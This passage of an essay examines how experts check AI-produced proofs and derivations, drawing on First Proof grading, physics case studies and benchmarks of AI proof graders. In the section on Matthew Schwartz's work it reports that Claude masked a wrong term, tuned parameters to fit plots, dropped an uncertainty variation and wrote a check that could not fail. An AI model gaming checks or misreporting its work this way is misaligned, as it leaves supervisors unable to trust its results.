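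Banerjee and Bhattacharjee measured the frequency of only two of the four kinds. They found smuggled premises in all eight proofs in their own audit. Of the 22 citations, they matched 16 to real papers and could not confirm or rule out the other six, so they confirmed no invented ones. They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "standard argument", which caught the smuggled premise in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase, often because the model had applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold.

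The second round is a better guide to stronger systems. The table below sorts its 22 failed solutions by the main fault the editors described in their summaries. The sorting is approximate because several solutions had more than one fault.

| Main fault | Solutions |
|---|---|
| A key step or definition rests on a source that does not support it | 8 |
| The answer is openly incomplete | 5 |
| The final answer is wrong | 3 |
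| A key step has no adequate argument and no source | 3 |
| The proof is of a different or weaker statement | 2 |
| The argument starts from false formulas | 1 |

Misused sources were the most common problem, unlike in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's small audit. Some were easy for the right expert to spot. On Larry Guth's problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

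ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was much harder to see. The problem is whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The proof needed a property to hold for every starting state, but ChatGPT cited a theorem that guarantees it only for "almost every" state, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The referees caught the error, though Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have found it subtle. To catch it, a reader has to compare the theorem's exact wording with what the proof needs, not just check that the theorem exists.

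Five of the 22 solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which saves a supervisor a lot of work, but the rest of the text was not always consistent with that statement. Momus introduced its answer to problem 9 as a partial solution but wrote much of it as if it were complete.

### Errors a human would not make

Abouzaid, of Stanford University, helps run First Proof. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he said the first round had taught the team how difficult checking can be. He said some of the mistakes were ones that no human who knew what all the words meant would make.

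Readers normally take a writer's command of technical language as evidence of what else the writer knows. A person who can discuss symplectic geometry fluently has spent years on it and will know that an edge touches its corners, so a referee can skip the basics and concentrate on the difficult ideas. This inference fails for a language model, which can use the vocabulary correctly and make an elementary mistake in the same paragraph. Momus's answer to problem 4 opened with two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes that could not be right at every scale, because doubling the size of the boxes multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32.

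Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who is not directly involved in First Proof, told Scientific American that models cite a result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. He said students also make errors, but not on purpose, whereas "the models are not very honest."

The incentive to guess could produce the same behaviour without any intention to deceive, so dishonesty may be the wrong explanation. Litt's comparison with students is still useful. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer, but that "AI has broken that signal."

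An expert may also be as generous to a model as one of Weber's mathematicians was to colleagues, and supply a justification the model never gave.

The second-round reports seem to partly contradict Litt, but they can't show how common the buried mistakes he describes are. The referees so often found the gap at the hardest step that an expert who went straight there would have caught most of the failures. But a referee who concentrates on the hard steps will mostly find errors there, and is less likely to report a mistake in the middle of a dull calculation.

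### What it is worth to know the answer

First Proof's graders had advantages that someone supervising a new result lacks. They knew the right answers, so they could reject three of the 22 failed solutions without finding a faulty line. They also knew the literature around each problem unusually well. For example, one of the referees appears to have been Richard Schwartz, whose earlier paper several systems had followed closely on problem 2.

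Above all, they knew which idea a proof was likely to need. In February, Nikhil Srivastava saw that ChatGPT's attempt at question 4 could not succeed, because the claim is false without a certain property of the polynomials and the attempt never used that property. Nelson knew that the strategy in ChatGPT's best attempt at question 2 could not work, so he found the error by looking for the first line that claimed more than is generally true.

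Nobody has these advantages with a new theorem, such as those in the papers OpenAI published in October 2026. A supervisor may not know whether the statement is true, and cannot check whether the proof is missing an idea that nobody has had yet. With equal time and training, that supervisor should do worse than First Proof's graders, so the graders' performance is best treated as an upper limit.

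The limit is less strict when the AI's proof differs from the human one. ProofCouncil solved problem 5 by a new route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. The referees still knew the conclusion was true, but they had to judge the argument on its own merits, much as they would for a new theorem. All three rated the proof essentially flawless. On problem 6, a referee who gave Moonshot's proof the same grade warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

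Supervisors of an important new result have no solution to compare the proof with, but they can partly make up for that. They can take months instead of two days, and many more people will want to read the proof. The extra time and readers helped with the Kepler conjecture, but experts missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma for years.

First Proof has not measured the upper limit. It treats a proof as correct if the referees accept it, so a wrong proof they all missed would count as a success for the AI system. No round included planted errors, and nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from the verdicts alone. Translating the 17 accepted proofs from June into Lean would give an estimate. Even one serious error among the 17 would mean that specialists had missed it in a proof of at most 12 pages, with a correct solution available for comparison.

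## Theoretical physics: AI derivations supervised by physicists

Unlike First Proof's graders, physicists who supervise an AI derivation usually have no finished solution to compare it with, but they can test its result in ways that most mathematicians can't.

Physicists need to supervise AI derivations because Lean can check very little of what physicists do. A physicist drops terms that ought to be small, takes limits without proving that they exist, and chooses conventions, such as where to put factors of 2π, that must stay the same throughout a long paper. Whether a term is small enough to drop depends on the physical situation as well as on logic.

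Physicists have several tests to make up for this, and each has gaps:

- **Units.** Both sides of an equation must have the same units. This catches a missing mass or length, but never a missing factor of 2.
- **Limiting cases.** A new result should turn into a known one when some quantity becomes very small or very large. A formula can be right in the limit and wrong everywhere else.
- **Symmetries.** The answer can't depend on arbitrary choices, such as which way the coordinates point. Many wrong formulas are symmetric too.
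- **Simulation.** A program can calculate the same quantity by brute force, but programs have bugs. Scientific American quotes the cosmologist Daniel Eisenstein on one that he thought could easily have sat unnoticed in a code for a long time.
- **Data.** An experiment tests the theory and the derivation together, if anyone can do the experiment.

### Fifty hours with Claude

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, spent two weeks directing Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. He gave it only written instructions and never edited its files. *Vibe physics*, his account on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes in unusual detail what went wrong.

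The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. It is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 for a spray that goes evenly in all directions. The simplest approximation includes only three particles, which can reach at most 3/4, so the predicted distribution of C drops abruptly to zero there. In the next approximation, the distribution goes to infinity just above 3/4. Physicists can fix this with resummation, which adds up the largest terms from every level of approximation.

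Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He had helped develop the method for two similar quantities, and a 1997 paper by Catani and Webber already gave part of the answer.

After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz thought it looked professional until he read it carefully. When he asked about a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong, Claude admitted that it had been masking the problem. He checked further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

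A later plot included a band showing the prediction's uncertainty, which physicists normally draw by varying several energy scales in the calculation and shading the range of results. Claude had left out one kind of variation because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), combined up to 495 settings of the scales and related parameters and reported an uncertainty of about 15–20% near the shoulder.

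The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into the hard collision, the jets and the faint radiation between them. Everything else in the paper depends on this formula. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences what was wrong, and Claude derived the correct version.

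Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to run, such as checking that the answer does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale, and each test revealed bugs. Claude could then do each one in about five minutes. Schwartz guesses that a student who did not know how to do the checks might need two weeks for each.

Some of Claude's checks were worthless. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with a known approximation, it produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, it replaced a complicated formula with the known result multiplied by a correction factor. That expression automatically equals the known result when the factor is 1, so the check of the limiting case could not fail.

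A comparison with simulation is normally strong evidence, but only if nobody adjusts the theory to fit the simulation. If the system that wrote the derivation also draws the plot and can change the curve, a wrong derivation will match almost as often as a right one. Then *f* is close to *s* in the approval formula, and a good match is very weak evidence that the derivation is right.

Schwartz says he spent 50–60 hours on the project, across 270 sessions and 110 drafts. That is at least five times the average Greiffenhagen's editors gave for refereeing a mathematics paper, although it includes directing the work as well as checking it. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so supervising the AI still saved him a lot of time.

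Asking Claude to check its work again exposed some of the errors, and a novice could have done that. But a novice would probably not have known that the missing variation belonged in the band, and would have had little reason to question a formula that an expert in the field had at first accepted. Asking other models would have helped only partly, because Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations too, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

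### A factor of two in the finished paper

After those 50 hours, the version dated 7 January 2026 still contained a small error in a formula for C, which anyone can check with a little trigonometry.

Physicists define C using three numbers, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which describe how the momentum spreads out in three perpendicular directions and add up to 1:

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

It is often easier to work with the particles directly. Let wₐ be particle a's share of the total momentum, counting only sizes and not directions, and let θₐᵦ be the angle between particles a and b. Squaring λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1 gives

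1 = (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²) + 2(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

The sum of squares equals the sum of wₐwᵦcos²θₐᵦ over every choice of a and b. The shares add up to 1, so the sum of wₐwᵦ over the same choices is also 1. Subtracting turns each cos² into sin², and therefore

C = (3/2) × the sum of wₐwᵦsin²θₐᵦ over every choice of a and b.

This sum counts each pair twice, as (a, b) and as (b, a). To count each pair once, the coefficient has to double from 3/2 to 3. Schwartz counts each pair once but keeps the 3/2, so the printed formula gives half the correct value.

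| Test | Correct formula | Printed formula | Exposes the slip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | none | none | No |
| Rotate the spray or relabel the particles | no change | no change | No |
| Two back-to-back particles | 0 | 0 | No |
| Three equal particles at 120° | 3/4 | 3/8 | Yes |
| Spray that is even in all directions | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |

In the fourth test, each particle has a share of 1/3 and sin² 120° is 3/4, so the three pairs sum to 3 × 1/9 × 3/4 = 1/4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3/4, the value the rest of the paper uses. A novice could run this test. The slip is harmless because the paper next gives a correct formula for three particles.

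A few lines later there is a mistake that none of these tests can find. For three particles, the paper writes C in terms of three positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1:

C = 6abc / ((a + b)(b + c)(c + a)).

It finds the largest possible C by maximising the numerator and ignoring the denominator. This method is not valid in general, but here, as in Weber's argument about primes, it leads to a true conclusion, which is that the maximum is 3/4 at a = b = c. A correct argument is just as short. Since a + b is at least 2√(ab), and likewise for the other two pairs, the denominator is at least 8abc, so C is at most 6/8.

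Neither slip affects the paper's main results, but they suggest that Schwartz's approval applies more to the tested results than to every line, as most physicists would probably expect.

### An idea from GPT-5 that passed peer review

A derivation can also be mostly correct and answer the wrong question. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, November 2025) proposed a way to tell whether certain changes to quantum mechanics conflict with relativity. *Physics Letters B* published the paper after peer review. Hsu says in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the main idea came from GPT-5. A referee who had only the preprint's acknowledgements would not have known this, because they mention AI "primarily" for checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

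Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear because the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes, does not depend on the system's current state. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which it does. Hsu had co-written a 2014 paper on the subject, and GPT-5 suggested the new approach when he asked it about that paper. He then had some copies of AI models generate steps of the derivation and others check them.

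The approach starts from the fact that relativity has no universal "now". Physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many different ways, and the predictions must not depend on the slicing. Suppose x and y are two places too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Moving the slice forward at x and then at y has to give the same state as doing it in the other order. If H is the ordinary part of the Hamiltonian and N is the part that depends on the state, Hsu's condition is that

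[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

for every allowed state. Here [A, B] means AB − BA, ħ is a constant of nature, and δ_y N(x) is the amount by which moving the slice at y changes N at x.

In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) objects that this condition tests for the wrong property. He compares Hsu's nonlinear examples with linear ones that are otherwise alike. A Hamiltonian is local if each of its terms involves only one place.

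| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | passes | passes |
| **Nonlocal** | fails | fails |

Making the theory nonlinear never changes the verdict, so the condition detects nonlocality. Hsu's two nonlinear examples that fail are both nonlocal.

Oppenheim says the condition leaves out entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob, who are far apart, share two particles whose spins are always opposite when measured. Before anyone measures, the average spin of Bob's particle is 0. If Bob's Hamiltonian is proportional to that average, it is also 0. When Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's particle is spin down, so its average spin becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian immediately becomes nonzero. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski used entanglement around 1990 to show that nonlinear theories like Weinberg's allow faster-than-light signals.

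Weinberg's local version was therefore a good test case, because physicists already knew it had problems, yet it satisfies Hsu's condition. Hsu noticed this. The result assumes that operations at distant places do not interfere with each other, and he argued that nonlinear evolution would eventually break that assumption.

This extra argument has not convinced other physicists. Oppenheim calls it unwarranted, and Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, finds it inconclusive and possibly wrong. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, says that Hsu mistakenly evolves both the state and the fields with the same transformation. Diósi tests this step in the limiting case where the nonlinearity is switched off, which should give standard quantum theory. Instead, the step implies that average values never change with time, which is false.

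The critics don't agree about the right answer, either. Oppenheim thinks that Weinberg's local version violates relativity and that Hsu reached a true conclusion by a bad argument. Diósi thinks Hsu's conclusion is also false, because the equation meets relativity's requirement that all slicings agree, although it still allows faster-than-light signals.

In a reply under Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu pointed out that a newer nonlinear theory by Kaplan and Rajendran fails his condition, although they believe it escapes the older objections. He suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, and added that the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory. This is a fair answer to the complaint that physicists had settled the matter decades ago, but it does not explain why the linear examples get the same verdicts.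 Kajuri does think the condition could help rule out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, whose nonlocality is hard to see.

Kajuri also raised an older result by Torre and Varadarajan, which shows that the slicing method fails in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest fields. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between widely separated slices, while his condition concerns tiny changes to one slice. The distinction seems reasonable, and Kajuri had already allowed that some version of the method might work.

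Hsu knew this subject well, so a lack of expertise does not explain the error. Oppenheim did not see it immediately either. He first wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics and complained only that the paper was unnecessary. He added the more serious objection to his post after a closer look.

A good student could carry out Oppenheim's comparison once someone had suggested it, as it only requires replacing an average value with the operator itself. It is much like an experimental control, where the researcher removes the supposed cause and sees whether the effect remains. Much of the algebra is correct, and a novice checking it line by line would have had little reason to try the comparison.

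### A formula for gluons

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) presents a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro guessed and an unreleased OpenAI model proved. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An amplitude is a quantity physicists use to calculate the probability of a particular interaction, and a tree amplitude includes only the simplest contributions. A gluon can spin in one of two ways relative to its motion, called plus and minus. Textbooks give an argument that tree amplitudes with one minus gluon and three or more plus gluons are zero.

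The textbook argument describes each of the n gluons with a vector, and these vectors can be chosen so that they are all perpendicular to each other. The amplitude can then be nonzero only if each vector pairs up with a momentum, but the calculation has at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude is zero.

However, that choice involves dividing by certain quantities, which are all zero if the gluons line up in a way called half-collinear. The argument then fails, and the amplitude need not be zero. Real particles can't line up this way, because it requires either complex momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. No experiment can test the result directly, so physicists had to rely on the other tests.

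The human authors already believed that these amplitudes existed and had worked them out by hand for up to six gluons. Their results depend only on signs. In the half-collinear case, an arrow in a flat plane represents each gluon, and the arrows add up to zero. Let s(i, j) be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. For four gluons the amplitude, without some standard factors, is

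½[s(2, 3)s(4, 1) + s(1, 2)s(3, 4)].

The six-gluon version has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for cases where a straight line separates arrow 1 from all the others, which describes one gluon decaying into the rest. It then guessed the general rule:

A is the product of ½[s(m, m + 1) + s(1, 2 + … + m)] for m from 2 to n − 1.

The last term compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Every factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude is also 1, 0 or −1.

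OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the internal model found the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones. It shows that most terms vanish in the decay case, which reduces the recursion to a single product equal to the guessed formula. OpenAI calls this a "formal proof". Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out on a forum for Lean users, in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, that the company had not said what it meant by that term. The preprint contains a written proof.

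According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the recursion and several general rules that such amplitudes must obey. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes how an amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy shrinks to zero.

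The soft theorem is easy to check for the last gluon. As that gluon's energy shrinks, the amplitude should become the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by ½[s(n − 1, n) + s(n, 1)]. The last factor in the formula equals this multiplier because the arrows add up to zero, which makes s(1, 2 + … + (n − 1)) equal to s(n, 1).

That check alone would not be enough. For example, a wrong formula, invented here, with s(m + 1, 1) in place of s(1, 2 + … + m) gives the right answer for three gluons and satisfies the soft theorem for the last gluon, for any number of gluons. But for four gluons with arrows (−3, −3), (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, −2), it gives 0, because s(2, 3) is +1 and s(3, 1) is −1. The hand calculation gives ½(1 + 1) = 1, and so does GPT-5.2 Pro's formula. Letting gluon 2 fade instead of the last one would also expose the error.

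A novice could do this four-gluon test with a pencil, but one who tried every combination of the four signs might reject a correct formula. GPT-5.2 Pro's formula disagrees with the hand result in four of the 16 combinations, but those four cannot occur in the decay case because the arrows have to add up to zero. Checking the full recursion takes much more training.

Later papers support the result. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) says that the amplitudes follow directly from the standard rules for calculating them. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) gives the usual argument that the amplitudes vanish and notes the half-collinear exception.

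Commentators disagree more about how impressive the result is. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, whose author once helped mentor Guevara, compares the internal model's 12-hour run to several months' work by an unusually bright student. But it complains that nobody outside the team can tell how much the humans contributed, because the team did not publish the prompts or outputs. Vasily Sotnikov commented that the exception should hardly surprise specialists, since the three-gluon amplitude exists for essentially the same reason. The blog's author replied that few people had probably thought it through.

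None of this makes the formula less trustworthy. The physicists had calculated the first few cases before the AI made its guess, so the AI could not adjust those answers to fit the guess, as Claude had done with Schwartz's plots. They also had a recursion that applied to any number of gluons. Hsu also had a known case to test his condition against, but when the condition gave an awkward result for Weinberg's theory, he added an argument to explain the result away.

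Even with good tests, outsiders need a lot of background to judge such a result. Krys writes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that he had spent four years on this subject for his doctorate and already knew more than half of the paper's references. He had never felt so able to assess AI at the frontier of research, but he still spent many hours reviewing the details, starting with his own thesis.

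## AI models as checkers of proofs

A supervisor who can't check a proof can ask another language model to check it. This takes minutes, costs little and needs no specialist, and many mathematicians now do it with their own drafts. How much the supervisor should trust the model's approval depends mostly on how many wrong proofs the model passes, as it would with a human referee.

### Agreement with human graders

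*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level, though some come from contests as hard as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection, marked the proofs correct or incorrect.

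About a tenth of the proofs received verdicts from two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error.

The researchers then had language models judge whether 292 of the proofs were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, nearly as often as two humans agreed with each other. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 fell below that baseline, at 61.4%.

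GPT-5 passed at most about 17% of the wrong proofs, even if all its disagreements were wrong proofs that it had passed. That would be a respectable false acceptance rate for a human. But the judges could decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, so the corpus may underrepresent the proofs that are hardest to check.

### Marks out of seven

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how far off a grader's judgment of a proof is. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They then tested different AI graders and built the best combination into ProofGrader, whose scores differ from the expert's by 0.93 points on average.

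ProofGrader does this using a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, and it averages several runs. The table shows how far three models' scores were above or below the experts' in a single run, depending on what the models received besides the problem and the proof.

| Extra material | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.92 | +1.03 | +1.50 |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | +0.80 | +1.29 |
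| Marking scheme | −0.38 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Both | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.63 |

Without help, all three models gave scores that were too high by about a point or more. The marking scheme made the most difference, probably because it shows the grader which steps matter. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the scheme caps the score at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. A grader without the scheme has to work out that the proof depends on that lemma.

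Nobody can write such a scheme for an open problem, so only the top row applies to someone supervising a new result. Dekoninck and colleagues found that an official solution barely affected yes-or-no verdicts (GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%), so the missing scheme may matter less when judging only whether a proof is right. But the proofs in both studies answer competition problems, which have short solutions and use a fairly small set of techniques.

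### Credit for proofs with fatal flaws

AI graders do worse on university mathematics. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had five models attempt 272 problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. A team of 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring over 1,300 proofs. They passed 67.7% of them, where a pass means that the logic is complete and only small gaps in the exposition remain. Seven AI graders then scored the same proofs. The results for three of them were:

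| Grader | Share of failed proofs it passed | Share of good proofs it passed | Effect of an approval on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 91% | × 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 88% | × 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 98% | × 1.3 |

For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama, the middle column follows from their overall pass rates. The last column is the ratio s/f from the approval formula.

A pass rate close to the experts' is weak evidence that a grader agrees with them about individual proofs, because wrong passes and wrong rejections can partly cancel out. Of the seven graders, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, passing 72.2% of all the proofs, but it passed two in five of the bad proofs and rejected one in eight of the good ones.

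GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall, but if only one proof in ten were correct, its approval would raise the chance that a proof is correct from 10% to just 21%. Some of the proofs it wrongly passed were near misses, which are where a supervisor most needs help, although passing them is less bad than passing nonsense. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of an otherwise plausible proof with a fatal gap because it confuses pointwise with uniform convergence, which is the mistake in the ε/3 argument.

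The experts' comments suggest why the AI graders are lenient. Human graders took off marks for missing assumptions, false premises and steps that relied on unproved claims, while the models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure or for following the instructions. In one problem about graphs, the AI solvers assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. In another, they assumed the correspondence they had to construct. Such proofs can still have the right layout, notation and conclusion, so a grader that rewards those features will give them marks.

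Two of the graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, with correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17. GPT-5.2 Pro did not have this bias.

Stricter instructions hardly helped. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, the correlation between its scores and the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Some models were also too strict in some fields. Llama scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 too low. The researchers think the models penalised proofs for leaving out routine steps, whereas the specialists accepted the gaps, much as Weber's mathematicians filled in the missing step about primes.

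All of these graders are old, and the best current models are probably much better. The general problem will probably remain even as the rates change, because errors are harder to spot in harder mathematics.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google's research agent Aletheia, which answered six of the ten First Proof questions in February, has a built-in checker. One part of the system writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a third part revises the solution until the verifier accepts it or the system stops. Human experts gave its answers to a set of Olympiad-level problems a score of 95.1%.

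In December 2025 Google's researchers ran an early version on 700 Erdős problems that were listed as open. It came back with 212 candidate solutions that had got past the verifier. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
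| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than half of those 13 answers turned out to be in the literature already.

So more than two thirds of the proofs that the verifier passed were wrong. It may still have been a fairly ordinary verifier, because the problems were very hard. As a rough simplification, suppose that Aletheia made one serious attempt at each problem and that everything it discarded was wrong. Then about 9% of its attempts were logically correct, and the verifier passed about 22% of the wrong ones. The reader in the first section, who accepts a fifth of wrong proofs, ends up with almost the same share of wrong proofs among those accepted when a tenth of all the proofs are correct.

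In reality, Aletheia could make several attempts, which raises the chance that a wrong proof gets through. If a verifier passes 20% of wrong proofs and a system keeps submitting new ones until one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 67% within five attempts and 89% within ten, assuming the attempts are independent. Anyone who uses a chatbot the way Liam Price does is running the same kind of loop, and when they get an approval, they should ask how many rejections came before it.

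The verifier also didn't help identify the 50 correct answers to the wrong question. Rejecting those answers required knowing what Erdős meant, as the people on the forum did with problem 728.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second AI checker, like a second human reader, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each passes 20% of wrong proofs, two independent checkers both pass only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them, but two identical ones still pass 20%.

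Real pairs of checkers are somewhere in between. If the correlation between their verdicts is r, the share of wrong proofs that both pass is 0.04 + 0.16r. The table also assumes that each checker accepts 95% of correct proofs, that their verdicts on correct proofs have the same correlation, and that one proof in ten is correct.

| Correlation | Wrong proofs that both pass | Confidence after both approve |
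|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |

Even a moderate correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of a majority vote, and figures from the Open Proof Corpus suggest that errors are highly correlated across runs of the same model. If five runs of GPT-5 had each been right 89.3% of the time independently, their majority vote would have been right 99% of the time. The vote agreed with the human verdict 90.8% of the time. Errors in the human verdicts explain some of the shortfall, but if those verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, agreement should still have been about 95%, so GPT-5 was mostly making the same mistakes on the same proofs in each run.

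Three of the four models tested were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs, compared with 85–88% on proofs by the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but Qwen3 did not. The gap in knowledge that leads a model to write a false step may also keep it from recognizing the error when it checks the proof. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for graders to give higher scores to models from the same family, but they measured how generous graders were on average. A grader could show no such favoritism and still miss errors that models in its family share.

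A supervisor should therefore prefer a checker from a different developer over another copy of the model that wrote the proof. But Schwartz found that GPT and Gemini shared some of Claude's oversights, so this may not be enough. Models from different companies learn from much of the same mathematical literature, including its mistakes. Changing the task may help more. For instance, the supervisor could give the checker only the theorem and ask for a counterexample.

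### Searching for errors in published papers

In October 2026, a team at MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used GPT-6.1 Sol to check recent preprints on a large scale. The model extracted the main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and sorted it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, a member of the team, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

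| Worst problem reported | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In absolute numbers, the model reported major errors in 39 of the earlier papers and 2 of the later ones. If the earlier rate had continued, the model would have reported major errors in two or fewer papers in a sample of 137 only about 1% of the time, so chance alone probably does not explain the drop.

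Gehrunger offers two other explanations. He thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean that the papers have improved. But some recent papers are also partly AI-generated, and errors in an AI's argument may be harder for a model to detect.

The second explanation probably can't account for most of the drop. Slightly more than a quarter of papers from August and September acknowledged using AI. Even if GPT-6.1 Sol had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the rate would have fallen only from about 6% to 4.5%. For the rate to fall to 1.5%, the model would have had to miss every major error in three quarters of them. But authors may well use AI without acknowledging it, and two papers are a small number to draw conclusions from. A better test would be to plant errors in both human and AI papers and compare how many the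 model finds in each.

A search for counterexamples can also detect only false theorems, so it would miss a flawed proof of a true theorem, such as Weber's argument about primes.

The great advantage of using AI to find mistakes in proofs is that a person can check what it finds. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI on a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol also found that one proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper misdescribes certain transformations, a mistake his co-author had noticed a few months before. If someone says that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, Castillo-Ramirez can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

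This difference between an objection and an approval matters more than any of the accuracy figures, because a reader can check a counterexample without trusting the model but has to rely on the model for an approval. In May 2026 Castelvecchi reported that models still missed many errors and objected to things that were correct. Missed errors can end up in the literature, and false objections waste a specialist's time.

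### Masullo's draft

AI checkers got their most public test so far in November 2026. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked for about twelve years, without using AI, on a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on 20 November in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), the same day an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof made with Claude. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, had been looking closely at Masullo's proof for months and that it was "so far looking good".

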